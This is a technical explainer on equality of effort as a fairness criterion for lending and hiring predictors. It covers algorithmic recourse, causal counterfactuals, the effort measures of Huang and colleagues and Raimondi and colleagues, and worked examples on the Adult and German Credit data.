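# Equality of effort as a fairness criterion for predictors

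## What does it mean for a prediction to take equal effort to change?

Equality of effort is a fairness criterion for predictors, the rules and trained models that give each person a decision or a score. Suppose a lender's predictor refuses loans to a man and a woman with otherwise similar finances. He would get the loan if he earned $200 more, but she would have to earn $400 more. Comparing the two decisions shows no difference, even though she needs twice the increase in earnings that he does. The two amounts come from an example in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026), which uses the term "masked inequality" for such differences when they are systematically associated with membership of a protected group.

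A predictor satisfies equality of effort when people in different protected groups would have to make equally large and equally difficult changes to get a different prediction.

### The parts of the definition

The prediction Ŷ is 1 if the applicant gets the loan and 0 if not. The protected attribute A (S in some papers) is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex, race or age.

Recourse is a change that a person can make to their own features to reverse an unfavourable prediction. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) gives the hypothetical case of someone with five credit cards and $3,250 of debt whom a classifier refuses credit. That person could reverse the decision by cutting the number of cards to three, cutting the debt to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. People cannot change some features freely.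 They cannot get younger, for example, and they can gain a doctorate but not lose one. A predictor that relies heavily on such features may leave some people with no recourse.

Comparing the options requires a cost function, a formula that turns a change in features into a single number. Ustun and colleagues require only that making no change scores zero and that a larger change never scores lower than a smaller one, so many formulas qualify. Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler (2022), in *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, divide each change by the range of the feature and add up the results. If incomes in the data have a range of $10,000 and the number of cards held has a range of ten, a raise of $400 scores 0.04 and closing one card scores 0.1, though few applicants would agree that closing a card is harder. Ustun and colleagues instead measure changes in population percentiles,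 and one of their formulas gives a higher score to a climb from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income than to a climb from the 50th to the 55th. Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, point out that verdicts about fairness depend heavily on the choice of cost function.

A person's required effort is the cost of the cheapest change that works. For someone with features x:

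r(x) = the smallest cost(x, x′) among all reachable x′ with Ŷ(x′) = 1

The simplest way to compare two groups is to average this number over the rejected members of each:

E[ r(X) | Ŷ = 0, A = 0 ] = E[ r(X) | Ŷ = 0, A = 1 ]

The effort gap is the difference between the two sides, or their ratio. *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues, 2019) proposed this comparison and measured effort as the distance from a person's features to the decision boundary, the line that separates accepted from rejected combinations of features. Most work on recourse counts only the move from refusal to acceptance. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) also counts the move from acceptance to refusal.

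Gupta and colleagues argue that recourse is worth having because it gives people some agency over decisions about them, and that unless it is equalised, a system could offer one group only a token version while covertly discriminating. They reject the objection that equalising recourse lowers the bar for disadvantaged people, because those who make it assume the bar was set correctly. Fang and colleagues add a practical reason for equalising effort. Applicants who face a larger burden are less likely to reverse a denial, and the denial itself may cut off the money they need to become creditworthy, so a gap can persist or grow from one application to the next.

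### Causal models and two kinds of counterfactual

Features rarely change one at a time. A raise usually ends up partly in the bank, and an applicant who needs both more income and more savings may get the second from the first. Researchers describe such links with a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved background factors. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work through a model with three variables. With the names schooling, income and savings attached to them, in arbitrary units, it reads:

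schooling := U₁

income := schooling + U₂

savings := schooling + income + U₃

The U terms are the background factors. An applicant with schooling 1, income 2 and savings 2 must have U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1, since no other values produce those three numbers.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 6. This applicant's total is 4. If her savings stayed fixed, she would need 2 more units of income. In the causal model, though, each extra unit of income also adds a unit of savings, so she needs only 1. In *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) object that plain distance from the boundary leaves out the downstream effects of people's actions and so generally mismeasures the effort required.

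That calculation used an interventional counterfactual. It sets her income to 3, regardless of its usual causes, and works out what would have followed. Her schooling stays at 1 because income does not cause schooling, and her savings come to 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation the same and explains an income of 3 by different background conditions. Schooling and U₂ must then add up to 3, which can happen in many ways. If U₂ rises to 2 and schooling stays at 1, savings are 3, the same as under the intervention. If schooling rises to 2 and U₂ stays at 1, savings are 4. If each is 1.5, savings are 3.5. The question has no single answer until someone specifies which background conditions count as close to the real ones.

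The distinction between interventional and backtracking counterfactuals matters most when the variable is the protected attribute. An interventional analysis of discrimination starts from a question like "what if this person's race had been different?" and uses a model to describe the person's counterfactual twin. Bynum and colleagues doubt that such a question always has a clear meaning, since social categories often help to define one another and so cannot be changed separately. With backtracking, they can hold race fixed and ask what would explain a different decision for the actual person.

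### How the criterion differs from other fairness criteria

Equal acceptance rates, or demographic parity, require the predictor to favour the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equal true positive rates, or equality of opportunity, require the same for the people whose actual outcome is good (Y = 1), such as applicants who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

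Counterfactual fairness requires each person, with features and group v, to get the same prediction as the twin v_a whom the causal model describes for any other value a of the protected attribute:

Ŷ(v) = Ŷ(v_a) for every a

These formulas use only the decisions, not each person's distance from the threshold, so a person who missed it by $1 counts the same as a person who missed it by $1,000. For example, suppose a lender accepts everyone who earns at least $3,000 a month, and five people apply from each of two groups.

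| Group | Monthly incomes ($) | Accepted | Shortfalls of the rejected ($) | Average shortfall ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 3,400; 3,100; 2,900; 2,800; 2,700 | 2 of 5 | 100; 200; 300 | 200 |
| A = 1 | 3,400; 3,100; 2,800; 2,600; 2,400 | 2 of 5 | 200; 400; 600 | 400 |

The acceptance rate is 40% in both groups. If the four accepted applicants are the only ones who would repay, the true positive rate is 100% in both. The rejected members of the group with A = 1 are still twice as far from the threshold as those in the other group.

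The same thing happens in whole populations. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues describe two groups whose incomes follow bell curves with the same centre, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 4. The predictor accepts everyone above the centre and is assumed to make no errors, so both groups have the same acceptance rate and the same error rate. But rejected people fall short of the cutoff by an average of about 0.8 in the first group and 1.6 in the second.

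One outlier can make a comparison of averages misleading, as an example from Kavouras and colleagues shows. A company's predictor accepts employees of two races for promotion at equal rates and turns down five of each. The mean cost of recourse is 2 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, but the second race's mean is higher only because one employee has a cost of 6. The other four average 1.25, well below the first race's mean.

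Equal effort does not guarantee equal acceptance rates either. A lender could refuse 10% of one group and 90% of another, with every refused applicant $200 short of the cutoff. The effort gap would be zero, but few people would call the lender fair for that reason.

In real data too, a model's predictions can be fair when the effort needed to change them is not. In mortgage data, Fang and colleagues found that rejected women needed more effort than rejected men even when models met the standard fairness criteria for predictions. Hiding the protected attribute does not ensure equal effort. Ustun and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 German credit records with gender left out, and recourse still took different amounts of effort for men and women with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) makes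 the widest comparison so far, covering five datasets, three types of model and three ways of searching for recourse. Corrections that made predictions fairer did not reliably make recourse fairer, and one common correction, which reweights the training data, increased the disparity in recourse. Cavus and Yardimci sampled at most 50 rejected people per group from each dataset, so the size of any single gap is less certain than the general pattern.

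### Two baselines, and two meanings of effort

In this literature, "baseline" can mean either the starting point or the comparator. The starting point is the state from which a person's required effort is counted, usually their present features. The comparator is the person or group whose required effort serves as the standard.

The applicant in the table who earns $2,600 has a required effort of $400, counted from her present income. The average rejected member of the group with A = 0 needs $200, so the gap between them is $200. The gap is only $100 if she is instead compared with the rejected member of that group whose income is nearest to hers, who earns $2,700. Changing the comparator changes the gap but not her required effort. If an auditor decides that she would be earning $2,800 had her employer not underpaid her, and counts from that income, her required effort falls to $200, whoever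 she is compared with.

Published definitions differ on both points. In *Fairness through Equality of Effort*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2019) compare a woman who applies for a loan with men of similar profile, while von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues compare a person with their counterfactual twin. Bynum and colleagues leave the choice to the user and acknowledge that any individual-level notion of fairness raises the question of what a fair baseline for comparison is.

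Effort can also mean either how hard a person has worked so far or what they would still have to do. Required effort is the second. Bynum and colleagues describe it as a difference between two possible states, not as a property of the individual. Two applicants who earn $2,600 a month are both $400 short, even if one climbed from $1,500 in three years and the other has earned the same amount throughout.

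Effort already spent is the subject of a different criterion. In *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), people who have made similar efforts in the past should receive similar predictions whatever their group. With E for past effort, the condition is:

Ŷ ⊥ A | E

Under this condition, group membership gives no further information about the prediction once past effort is known. A predictor can meet the condition and still leave the rejected members of one group much further from acceptance than those of another, because the formula, like the formulas for acceptance rates, does not include how far each person is from being accepted.

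### Where the idea came from

Several research teams developed the idea in 2019. Ustun and colleagues presented their work on recourse at a conference in January. In March, Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, introduced "effort unfairness", the inequality in the effort that members of each group need to reach the outcome they want. They were worried that equal error rates could miss this inequality, since two groups may suffer wrong decisions equally often even though members of the advantaged group can overturn theirs easily and members of the other cannot. Gupta and colleagues presented their comparison of average distances in September.

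In November, Huang and colleagues named equality of effort and gave the first causal definition of it, for a single changeable attribute such as a credit score. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues applied causal models to fair recourse in 2020. Raimondi and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2022, which allowed several attributes to change at once. Bynum and colleagues introduced the backtracking version in 2024.

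## How is effort measured when one attribute can change?

The original causal definition, by Huang and colleagues (first a preprint, with a revised version published in April 2020), measures effort along a single attribute, such as credit score or education level. Later work, such as Fang and colleagues', adds more attributes and explicit costs.

Huang and colleagues use the term "treatment variable", written T, for the attribute that can change. Its levels are ordered from low to high, and a decision may legitimately depend on it. A person's other known attributes, such as age or working hours, form a set of covariates, X.

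### The smallest sufficient level

An applicant whom a lender has refused might ask how much her credit score would have to improve before her chance of approval reached 80%. The 80% is the target probability, γ. Let Yᵢ(t) be the outcome that person i would have if her score were t, with 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Its expected value, E[Yᵢ(t)], is her chance of a loan at that score. The smallest sufficient level is

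Ψᵢ(γ) = the smallest t for which E[Yᵢ(t)] ≥ γ

and her γ-minimum effort is the distance to that level from her present one, tᵢ:

Ψᵢ(γ) − tᵢ

Suppose her score is 620, and her chance of approval would reach 65% at 660 and 80% at 700. Her minimum effort is then 40 points for γ = 0.65 and 80 points for γ = 0.8.

This is required effort with one changeable feature, counted in points. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the money or other resources needed to change the feature by that many points. Recourse requires a change that is certain to reverse a decision, whereas here the change only has to make a good outcome likely enough. Y is the outcome recorded in a dataset, so the published definition is used to audit data. To audit a predictor, one can replace Y with the predictor's output, Ŷ.

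### Matching similar people

A dataset contains one outcome for each person, at the level of T that the person actually had. Outcomes at other levels have to be estimated from similar people. Huang and colleagues find those people by adapting situation testing, a legal method for detecting discrimination. Testers put two similar people from different groups in the same situation, and if the one from the marginalised group gets worse treatment, there may be a case to bring to court (Carey and Wu, 2022, *The Fairness Field Guide*).

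Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, explain the version for datasets. For a given individual, the auditor picks the most similar people from each group and compares how often each set received a favourable decision. A difference above some threshold, typically 5%, counts as discrimination. The auditor measures similarity using only attributes that directly cause the decision, so two loan applicants can be a good match even if they differ in ways that have no bearing on the loan.

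Huang and colleagues keep the matching but compare levels of T instead of rates of favourable decisions. They collect a set I of people who have the same or similar covariates and the same or similar level of T as the individual, and split it by protected attribute into I⁺ (men, say) and I⁻ (women). For each half they estimate the smallest level at which the average chance of a good outcome reaches γ. The individual has equality of effort if

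Ψ(γ) for I⁺ = Ψ(γ) for I⁻

and the effort discrepancy δ(γ) is the left side minus the right. A negative value means that women need the higher level. Since everyone in I starts from about the same level, people who need equal levels also need equal effort.

Deciding how similar matched people must be is a matter of judgement. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that requiring identical matches usually leaves many people with no match, while a looser rule includes people whose circumstances differ. Comparators other than matched people are also possible.

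### Comparing whole groups

For a verdict on a whole system, such as all applicants to a university, Huang and colleagues replace the two matched halves with all the men and all the women in the dataset, D⁺ and D⁻:

Ψ(γ) for D⁺ = Ψ(γ) for D⁻

The formula has no term for starting level, which may differ considerably between men and women in the whole dataset. If both groups need level 3, the discrepancy is zero, even if the average man is at level 2 and has one level to climb while the average woman is at level 1 and has two. Conversely, if men need level 3 and women need level 4, while the average man is at level 2 and the average woman at level 3, each has one level to climb, but the formula gives a discrepancy of one level.

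The system-level criterion therefore compares the levels that each group must reach, but does not compare effort as the individual definition does. Subtracting each group's average starting level from its target level would bring the two closer. Huang and colleagues warn that a simple comparison may be inappropriate when groups differ in attributes such as outstanding debt, and they suggest separating direct from indirect causal effects in such cases. A simpler remedy is to compare only men and women who start from the same level, as Huang and colleagues do in one of their experiments.

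### Averaging over several targets

Decision-makers may use more than one target probability. The average effort discrepancy, or AED, is the mean of the discrepancies over a set Γ of targets:

AED = (1/|Γ|) × Σ δ(γ)

If the targets fill a whole range from γ₁ to γ₂, an integral replaces the sum:

AED = 1/(γ₂ − γ₁) × ∫ δ(γ) dγ

The algorithm reports discrimination when the size of the AED reaches a threshold that the user sets.

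The integral looks awkward, because it requires the level for every possible chance, whereas estimation produces the chance for every level. Let f(t) be a group's chance of a good outcome at level t, and let t₁ and t₂ be the levels at which it reaches γ₁ and γ₂. If f is continuous and always rises, a theorem about inverse functions gives

∫ Ψ(γ) dγ = γ₂t₂ − γ₁t₁ − ∫ f(t) dt

where the first integral runs from γ₁ to γ₂ and the second from t₁ to t₂. Suppose men's chance starts at zero and rises by 0.2 with each level, and the targets run from 0.2 to 0.4. Men reach those targets at levels 1 and 2, so the right side is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3. Dividing by the width of the range, 0.2, gives an average required level of 1.5. If women's chance rises by only 0.1 with each level, the same steps give an average of 3, and the AED is −1.5 levels. (The closed formula that Huang and colleagues print leaves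 out the division by the width.)

Because the discrepancies keep their signs, they can cancel. Keep the men as they are, but suppose that women start with a chance of 0.25 and gain 0.1 with each level:

| Target γ | Level men need | Level women need | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1 |

The AED is zero, so the algorithm finds no discrimination, even though men need a higher level at one target and women at another. Averaging the absolute discrepancies would give two thirds of a level. An auditor who cares about the most demanding target, perhaps because it determines who gets the best loans, would want to see each discrepancy separately.

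### Three ways to estimate the chances

All of these formulas require the chance of a good outcome at levels of the attribute that people did not have. Huang and colleagues estimate this chance in three ways.

Outcome regression fits an equation to the data:

E[Y | T, X] = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃XT

The last term lets the benefit of a higher T depend on the covariates. Averaging over a group whose mean covariates are x̄, and solving for the level at which the chance equals γ, gives

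Ψ(γ) = (γ − β₀ − β₂x̄) / (β₁ + β₃x̄)

In both the preprint and the published paper, the printed solution leaves out x̄, although the line above it includes the covariates. For example, suppose the only covariate is whether someone works full time, as 80% of men and 40% of women do, and the coefficients are β₀ = 0, β₁ = 0.1, β₂ = 0.25 and β₃ = 0.125. For γ = 0.7, with x̄ included, men need level 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and women need level 0.6/0.15 = 4. The printed formula gives 0.45/0.225 = 2 for both, and it always gives both groups the same level when one set of coefficients is used for everyone.

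Propensity weighting uses the outcomes of people who really are at the level in question, and reweights them to resemble the people whose prospects are being estimated. The propensity score r(t, x) is the probability that someone with covariates x has level t. To estimate how people at level t would fare at level t′, each person i at level t′ gets the weight

wᵢ = r(t, xᵢ) / r(t′, xᵢ)

and the estimate is the weighted average of their outcomes. Take 100 younger and 100 older women. At level 2 there are 20 younger and 60 older women, and at level 4 there are 40 younger and 20 older. Of the women at level 4, 40% of the younger and 80% of the older have a high income, which makes 32 out of 60, or 53%. The women at level 2 are mostly older, though, so 53% understates how they would do at level 4. Each younger woman at level 4 gets a weight of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and each older woman a weight of 0.6/0.2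 = 3, and the weighted average comes to 70%.

The weights grow very large when r(t′, x) is small, so a few unusual people can largely determine the result. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that small scores make such estimates unstable and that slight errors in the score model can change the estimates considerably. They mention two remedies: leaving out people with very small scores, and combining weighting with regression so that the estimate holds if either the score model or the regression model is right.

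The third method uses a structural causal model, drawn as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and intervenes to set T to t for everyone in the group. If T is education and the graph has an arrow from education to working hours, the hours change too, and any effect this has on income counts towards the result. A regression that includes hours as a covariate would hold them fixed and miss this effect.

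### What the estimates assume

Each method depends on the absence of hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that affect both T and the outcome. Parental wealth could be one. If wealthy parents pay for a longer education and also find their children well-paid jobs, the estimated effect of education will include income that came from the parents' help, and the required level of education will be too low. If parents do this more for sons than for daughters, the gap will also be wrong.

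In the published version, Huang and colleagues also assume that one person's level of T does not affect anyone else's outcome. This is reasonable for a single applicant considering another year of study, but less so for a whole population, since employers may ask for more once degrees are common. They further assume that the auditor sees every variable the decision-maker used.

Monotonicity, the assumption that a higher T brings a higher chance of a good outcome, is easier to check. In the experiments below, every estimate rises from one level of education to the next.

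### Education and income in the Adult data

Huang and colleagues tried the method on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of American census records. The outcome is a high income (above $50,000 a year), the protected attribute is sex, and the treatment variable is education, which they sorted into five levels from 0 to 4. The covariates are age, marital status, type of employer and working hours. They reduced each covariate to two values because the data were sparse. They used a standard algorithm to infer the causal graph from the data, allowing no arrows from income to the other variables, or from education, work and marriage to sex and age.

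These are the estimated chances of a high income at each level of education:

| Level | Weighting, men | Weighting, women | Regression, men | Regression, women | Causal model, men | Causal model, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.196 | 0.048 | 0.086 | 0.026 | 0.164 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.066 | 0.214 | 0.051 | 0.239 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.513 | 0.211 | 0.491 | 0.190 | 0.498 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 0.736 | 0.416 | 0.781 | 0.497 | 0.741 | 0.469 |
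| 4 | 0.842 | 0.485 | 0.933 | 0.807 | 0.859 | 0.706 |

With γ = 0.7 and the causal model, men need education level 3, where their chance is 0.741, and women need level 4, where theirs is 0.706. Huang and colleagues report this as a gap of 1 and as evidence of significant discrimination, though the gap is −1 under their own definition, men minus women. Regression gives the same two levels. Under weighting, women reach only 0.485 at the top level, so no level of education is enough for them and the gap is undefined.

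The results for several targets are:

| Target γ | Estimator | Level men need | Level women need | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Weighting | 3 | none | undefined |
| 0.7 | Regression | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.7 | Causal model | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.5 | Weighting | 2 | none | undefined |
| 0.5 | Regression | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.5 | Causal model | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.49 | Weighting | 2 | none | undefined |
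| 0.49 | Regression | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.49 | Causal model | 2 | 4 | −2 |

At γ = 0.5 the estimators give different results even for men, who need level 2 under weighting and level 3 under the other two methods. This is because the methods' estimates for level 2, which differ by about 0.02, fall on either side of the target. Lowering the target to 0.49 doubles the gap under the causal model and leaves it unchanged under regression. With only five levels, a small change in an estimate can move a group by a whole level, and Huang and colleagues give no margins of error.

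They describe the three sets of estimates as generally consistent. That description fits the estimates for men, but those for women at level 4 range from 0.485 to 0.807. The direction of the gap is much clearer than its size, because men have the higher chance at every level under every method. There is therefore no target at which women would need less education than men.

It is unclear what the extra level means in practice, because the preprint and the published version define levels 3 and 4 differently. In the preprint, level 3 is some college or an associate degree, and level 4 is a bachelor's degree or higher. In the published version, level 3 runs from an academic associate degree to a master's or professional degree, and level 4 is a doctorate. Both versions report the same estimated chances, which cannot fit both groupings. Depending on which grouping was used, women need either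 a bachelor's degree where men need some college, or a doctorate where men need at least an academic associate degree.

Huang and colleagues also looked separately at people who start from the same level, which removes the problem of unequal starting levels. Under all three methods, men who start at level 0 need to reach level 3 for an even chance of a high income. The paper gives level 4 for women, which holds for regression and the causal model, but under weighting their probability at level 4 is only 0.497, just short of the 0.5 target.

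For the individual version, they picked three women at random and matched each with similar men and women. With a target of γ = 0.5, the first woman, who starts at level 0, needs level 4, while the matched men need level 3. The men's chance at level 3 is 0.501, so a target of 0.51 would move them to level 4 too and remove the gap. The second woman also has a gap of one level at γ = 0.5. For the third, the matched men need level 4, but the matched women don't reach the target at any level, since their chance at the top level is 0.487.

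All of this concerns the returns to education in the labour market. It involves no lender's or employer's predictor, so the gaps cannot be attributed to a single decision-maker.

### Repairing the data

If a dataset fails the test, Huang and colleagues propose to repair it before anyone trains a model on it. They fit one regression for men and another for women, and choose the coefficients that minimise

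Σ (predicted chance − actual outcome)² + λ × AED²

The first part keeps the predictions close to the data, and the second penalises an average discrepancy. A larger λ makes the penalty heavier. The method then replaces each person's recorded outcome with a random draw from the new predictions. For example, someone whose predicted chance of a high income is 0.7 has a 70% chance of being given a high income in the repaired data, whatever they actually earned.

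After the repair with λ = 5, the difference between men's and women's chances of a high income, averaged over all levels of education, was −0.0136. Huang and colleagues also ran an existing repair designed for demographic parity, which alters the covariates until they no longer reveal a person's sex. It left a difference of 0.2628. The average difference in the unrepaired data was 0.187 under regression, 0.195 under the causal model and 0.266 under weighting (see the table above), so the demographic-parity repair reduced the difference little, if at all. The new method also changed the data less, with a chi-squared measure of 34,778 against 37,997.

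The evidence does not establish Huang and colleagues' conclusion that their repair removed all of the effort discrepancy. The figure of −0.0136 is a difference in chances, not in required levels of education, and it averages signed differences, which can cancel out. Discrepancies can also cancel out in the penalty. When both regressions are straight lines, the AED equals the discrepancy at the average target, so two lines that cross there incur no penalty. The men and women in the earlier example, with discrepancies of +1, 0 and −1, would count as perfectly repaired. A penalty on the squared discrepancy at each target would avoid this.

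### When one attribute is not enough

Both Raimondi and colleagues and Makhlouf and colleagues consider the restriction to a single attribute the main limitation of the definition. In the Adult results under weighting, for example, no amount of education gives women an even chance of a high income. Some might still have one if they worked longer hours, moved to a different type of employer, or combined a little more education with slightly longer hours. The method holds hours and employer type fixed or lets them change only as a result of education, so it cannot find the easiest combination.

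The verdict may also depend on which attribute the auditor picks, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. Women could need to add more education than men to have the same chance of a high income, but no more hours of work, or the other way round. Even for education, counting levels treats a move from level 0 to level 1 as the same effort as a move from level 3 to level 4, although finishing primary school and finishing a doctorate take very different amounts of time and money.

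## How is effort measured when several attributes can change?

Raimondi and colleagues still compare similar people but drop the single treatment variable. For each person the predictor rejects, they look for the combination of changes that would reverse the decision with the least effort, and then compare that effort between groups. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) devised this search in *Algorithmic Recourse* and called it recourse through minimal interventions.

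### Finding the cheapest combination

As before, an intervention sets features to new values and the causal model supplies the side effects. For a rejected person with features x, required effort becomes

r(x) = the smallest cost(d) among feasible changes d for which Ŷ(x_d) = 1 and x_d is plausible

Here d lists the changes the person makes, and x_d is the person's full set of features after those changes and their side effects. A change is feasible if the person can carry it out. A result is plausible if someone could realistically have those features.

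Karimi and colleagues call a feature actionable if people can change it directly, as they can a bank balance. A credit score is mutable but not actionable, because it may rise when a person's savings do, but nobody can set their own score. Race is immutable, and the method also forbids interventions on anything that causes an immutable feature. An auditor can also limit how far a feature may change.

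The new value of a feature depends on whether the person acts on it:

acted on: new value = old value + d_j

not acted on: new value = old value + f_j(new causes) − f_j(old causes)

The function f_j is the part of the structural equation that depends on the feature's causes. Background factors stay the same, so they cancel out. This requires equations in which the background factor is an added term, and no hidden confounders.

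The cost is the range-normalised sum:

cost(d) = Σ |d_j| / R_j

where R_j is the range of feature j. The sum covers only the features that the person acts on, so side effects are free. (Whether a formula like this matches what changes really cost people is a separate question.)

Suppose a person's score is the sum of two attributes, X₁ and X₂, and must rise by 3. Raising either attribute by one unit takes one unit of effort, and X₂ rises by half of any rise in X₁. If the person raises X₁ by 2, X₂ rises by 1 without further effort, so the score rises by 3 for 2 units of effort. A method that treats the attributes as unconnected would calculate the effort as 3 units.

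Karimi and colleagues give a case from German Credit, the dataset that Ustun and colleagues also used. A predictor classes a 32-year-old man as a risky customer for a loan of 1,938 over 24 months. The causal search finds that he could wait one year and borrow 800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. A search that ignores causal effects tells him to wait six years. Ages in the data run from 19 to 75 and loans from 250 to 18,424, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), so the costs are

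causal plan: 1/56 + 800/18,174 ≈ 0.062

non-causal plan: 6/56 ≈ 0.107

The first is 42% lower, matching the reduction that Karimi and colleagues report. For 50 people whom the predictor rejected, the non-causal plans required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones when the predictor was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

Causal effects can also make recourse harder. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1, and an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If her spending stays the same, a raise of 0.5 is enough. If she spends half of every raise, she needs a raise of 1. If she spends all of it, no raise will ever be enough. A non-causal search would return a raise of 0.5, which would not get her the loan in the last two cases.

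The gain also depends on the form of the intervention. In the version that Raimondi and colleagues use, acting on a feature cuts it off from its causes. Someone who raises X₁ by 1 and deliberately raises X₂ by 1.5 gains only 2.5 points, because X₂ no longer responds to X₁. Karimi and colleagues point out that this is often unrealistic, since a person who borrows from family to top up a bank balance will probably keep saving from their salary. They therefore offer an additive form, in which X₂ would rise by 0.5 in response to X₁ and by another 1.5 through deliberate action, for a total gain of 3. Fang and colleagues use additive shifts for the causal version of their lending measure.

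Both forms assume that the background factors will be the same the next time the person applies. Plečko and colleagues question this with the example of a student who fails an exam, goes to office hours and resits two weeks later. Her ability is probably the same, but her sleep and stress levels may differ, so the calculated change that would have been enough the first time may not be enough for the resit.

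### From individual costs to a verdict

To judge how a predictor treats one person, Raimondi and colleagues use a matched set I, as Huang and colleagues do, but here I⁺ is the protected group and I⁻ is the other group. The average minimal effort of each half, Φ, is the mean of r(x) over its rejected members. The average cost ratio, or ACR, is

ACR = Φ(I⁺) / Φ(I⁻)

Equality of effort holds if the ratio is 1. A ratio of 2 means that rejected people in the protected group need twice as much effort on average. Unlike γ-minimum effort, the ratio needs no target probability.

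The ratio leaves out people who have no recourse at all. Suppose a predictor rejects ten women and ten men. All the men have recourse, at an average cost of 2. Five of the women also have recourse at an average cost of 2, but nothing the other five can do would change the decision. The cost ratio is 1, which looks fair. The recourse discrepancy, or RD, is meant to catch such cases:

RD = share of I⁻ with recourse − share of I⁺ with recourse

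In this example it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The algorithm combines the two measures as follows:

1. The auditor supplies the data, the limits on what people can change, and two tolerances, τ for the cost ratio and ε for the recourse discrepancy.
2. If the audit concerns one person, the algorithm collects the people most similar to that person. Otherwise it uses the whole dataset.
3. It splits these people by protected attribute, picks out the rejected ones and searches for the cheapest recourse for each. If it finds any, it records the cost. If not, it adds the person to a counter.
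4. It computes the ACR and the RD.
5. If the RD is at least ε in either direction, it reports inequality. Otherwise it reports equality when the ACR is at most τ and inequality when the ACR is higher.

The second step measures how similar two people are by adding up the differences between their features. A difference in a numerical feature counts as a fraction of that feature's range, and a difference in a category counts as 1. In the German data, having different types of housing therefore makes two people as dissimilar as an age gap of 56 years, the full age range.

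The counter in the third step counts the people without recourse, but the definition of RD uses the people with recourse, so the computed RD has the wrong sign. The verdict stays the same because the algorithm uses only the absolute value of RD, but an auditor who relied on the sign would conclude that the wrong group had less recourse.

The last step has a more serious flaw, because it checks only whether the ratio is too high. With τ = 1.2, a ratio of 2 fails but a ratio of 0.5 passes, although in both cases one group needs twice as much effort as the other. Swapping the labels of the two groups can turn a fail into a pass. An auditor who only wants to detect harm to the protected group might accept this, but a pass does not establish equality of effort as Raimondi and colleagues define it. Requiring the ratio to lie between 1/τ and τ would fix this.

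### A test on simulated people

Raimondi and colleagues first tried the algorithm on 1,000 simulated people with two features that they could change:

X₂ := αA + U₂

X₃ := U₃

The protected attribute A is 0 or 1 with equal probability. U₂ and U₃ are normally distributed with variance 1 and means of 3 and 0, respectively. A good outcome becomes more likely as X₂ + X₃ rises, and a logistic regression learns to predict it. With α = 2, people with A = 1 have an advantage of 2 over the protected group.

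For protected individuals, the cost ratio averaged about 1.5 when the comparison covered the nearest 20% of the dataset and about 2 when it covered everyone. The ratio stayed at 1 when α was zero and grew with α.

A short calculation gives a ratio of 1.9, close to the reported 2. X₂ + X₃ averages 3 in the protected group and 5 in the other, with a variance of 2 in each, and the cutoff is at about 4. Rejected people fall short of the cutoff by an average of 1.58 in the protected group and 0.83 in the other. The calculation also resolves an ambiguity in the printed definition, which divides the total effort by the size of the whole set. Counting accepted people as needing no effort would give a ratio of about 6, so the reported figure evidently averages over rejected people only.

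The measure thus detects an inequality that Raimondi and colleagues had built in. Simpler criteria would also detect it, because this predictor would accept about 24% of the protected group and 76% of the other group.

### The German Credit results

The second test used four features from the German Credit dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. Applicants could change their age, which could only increase, and the amount of credit, so effort here means getting older or borrowing less. The length of the loan could change only as a side effect.

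| Data | ACR, nearest 20% | ACR, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, α = 2 | about 1.5 | about 2 |
| German Credit | about 3 | about 1.3 |

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that group fairness measures may miss unfairness to individuals. Widening the comparison lowered the ratio in the German data but raised it in the simulated data, so the fairness assessment depends heavily on the choice of comparator.

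The figure of 3 is an average of many individual ratios, and such averages tend to overstate a gap. Ratios of 2 and 0.5, for example, represent equal and opposite gaps, but their average is 1.25 rather than 1. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the average ratio for the unprotected group stayed below 0.8 however wide the comparison was.

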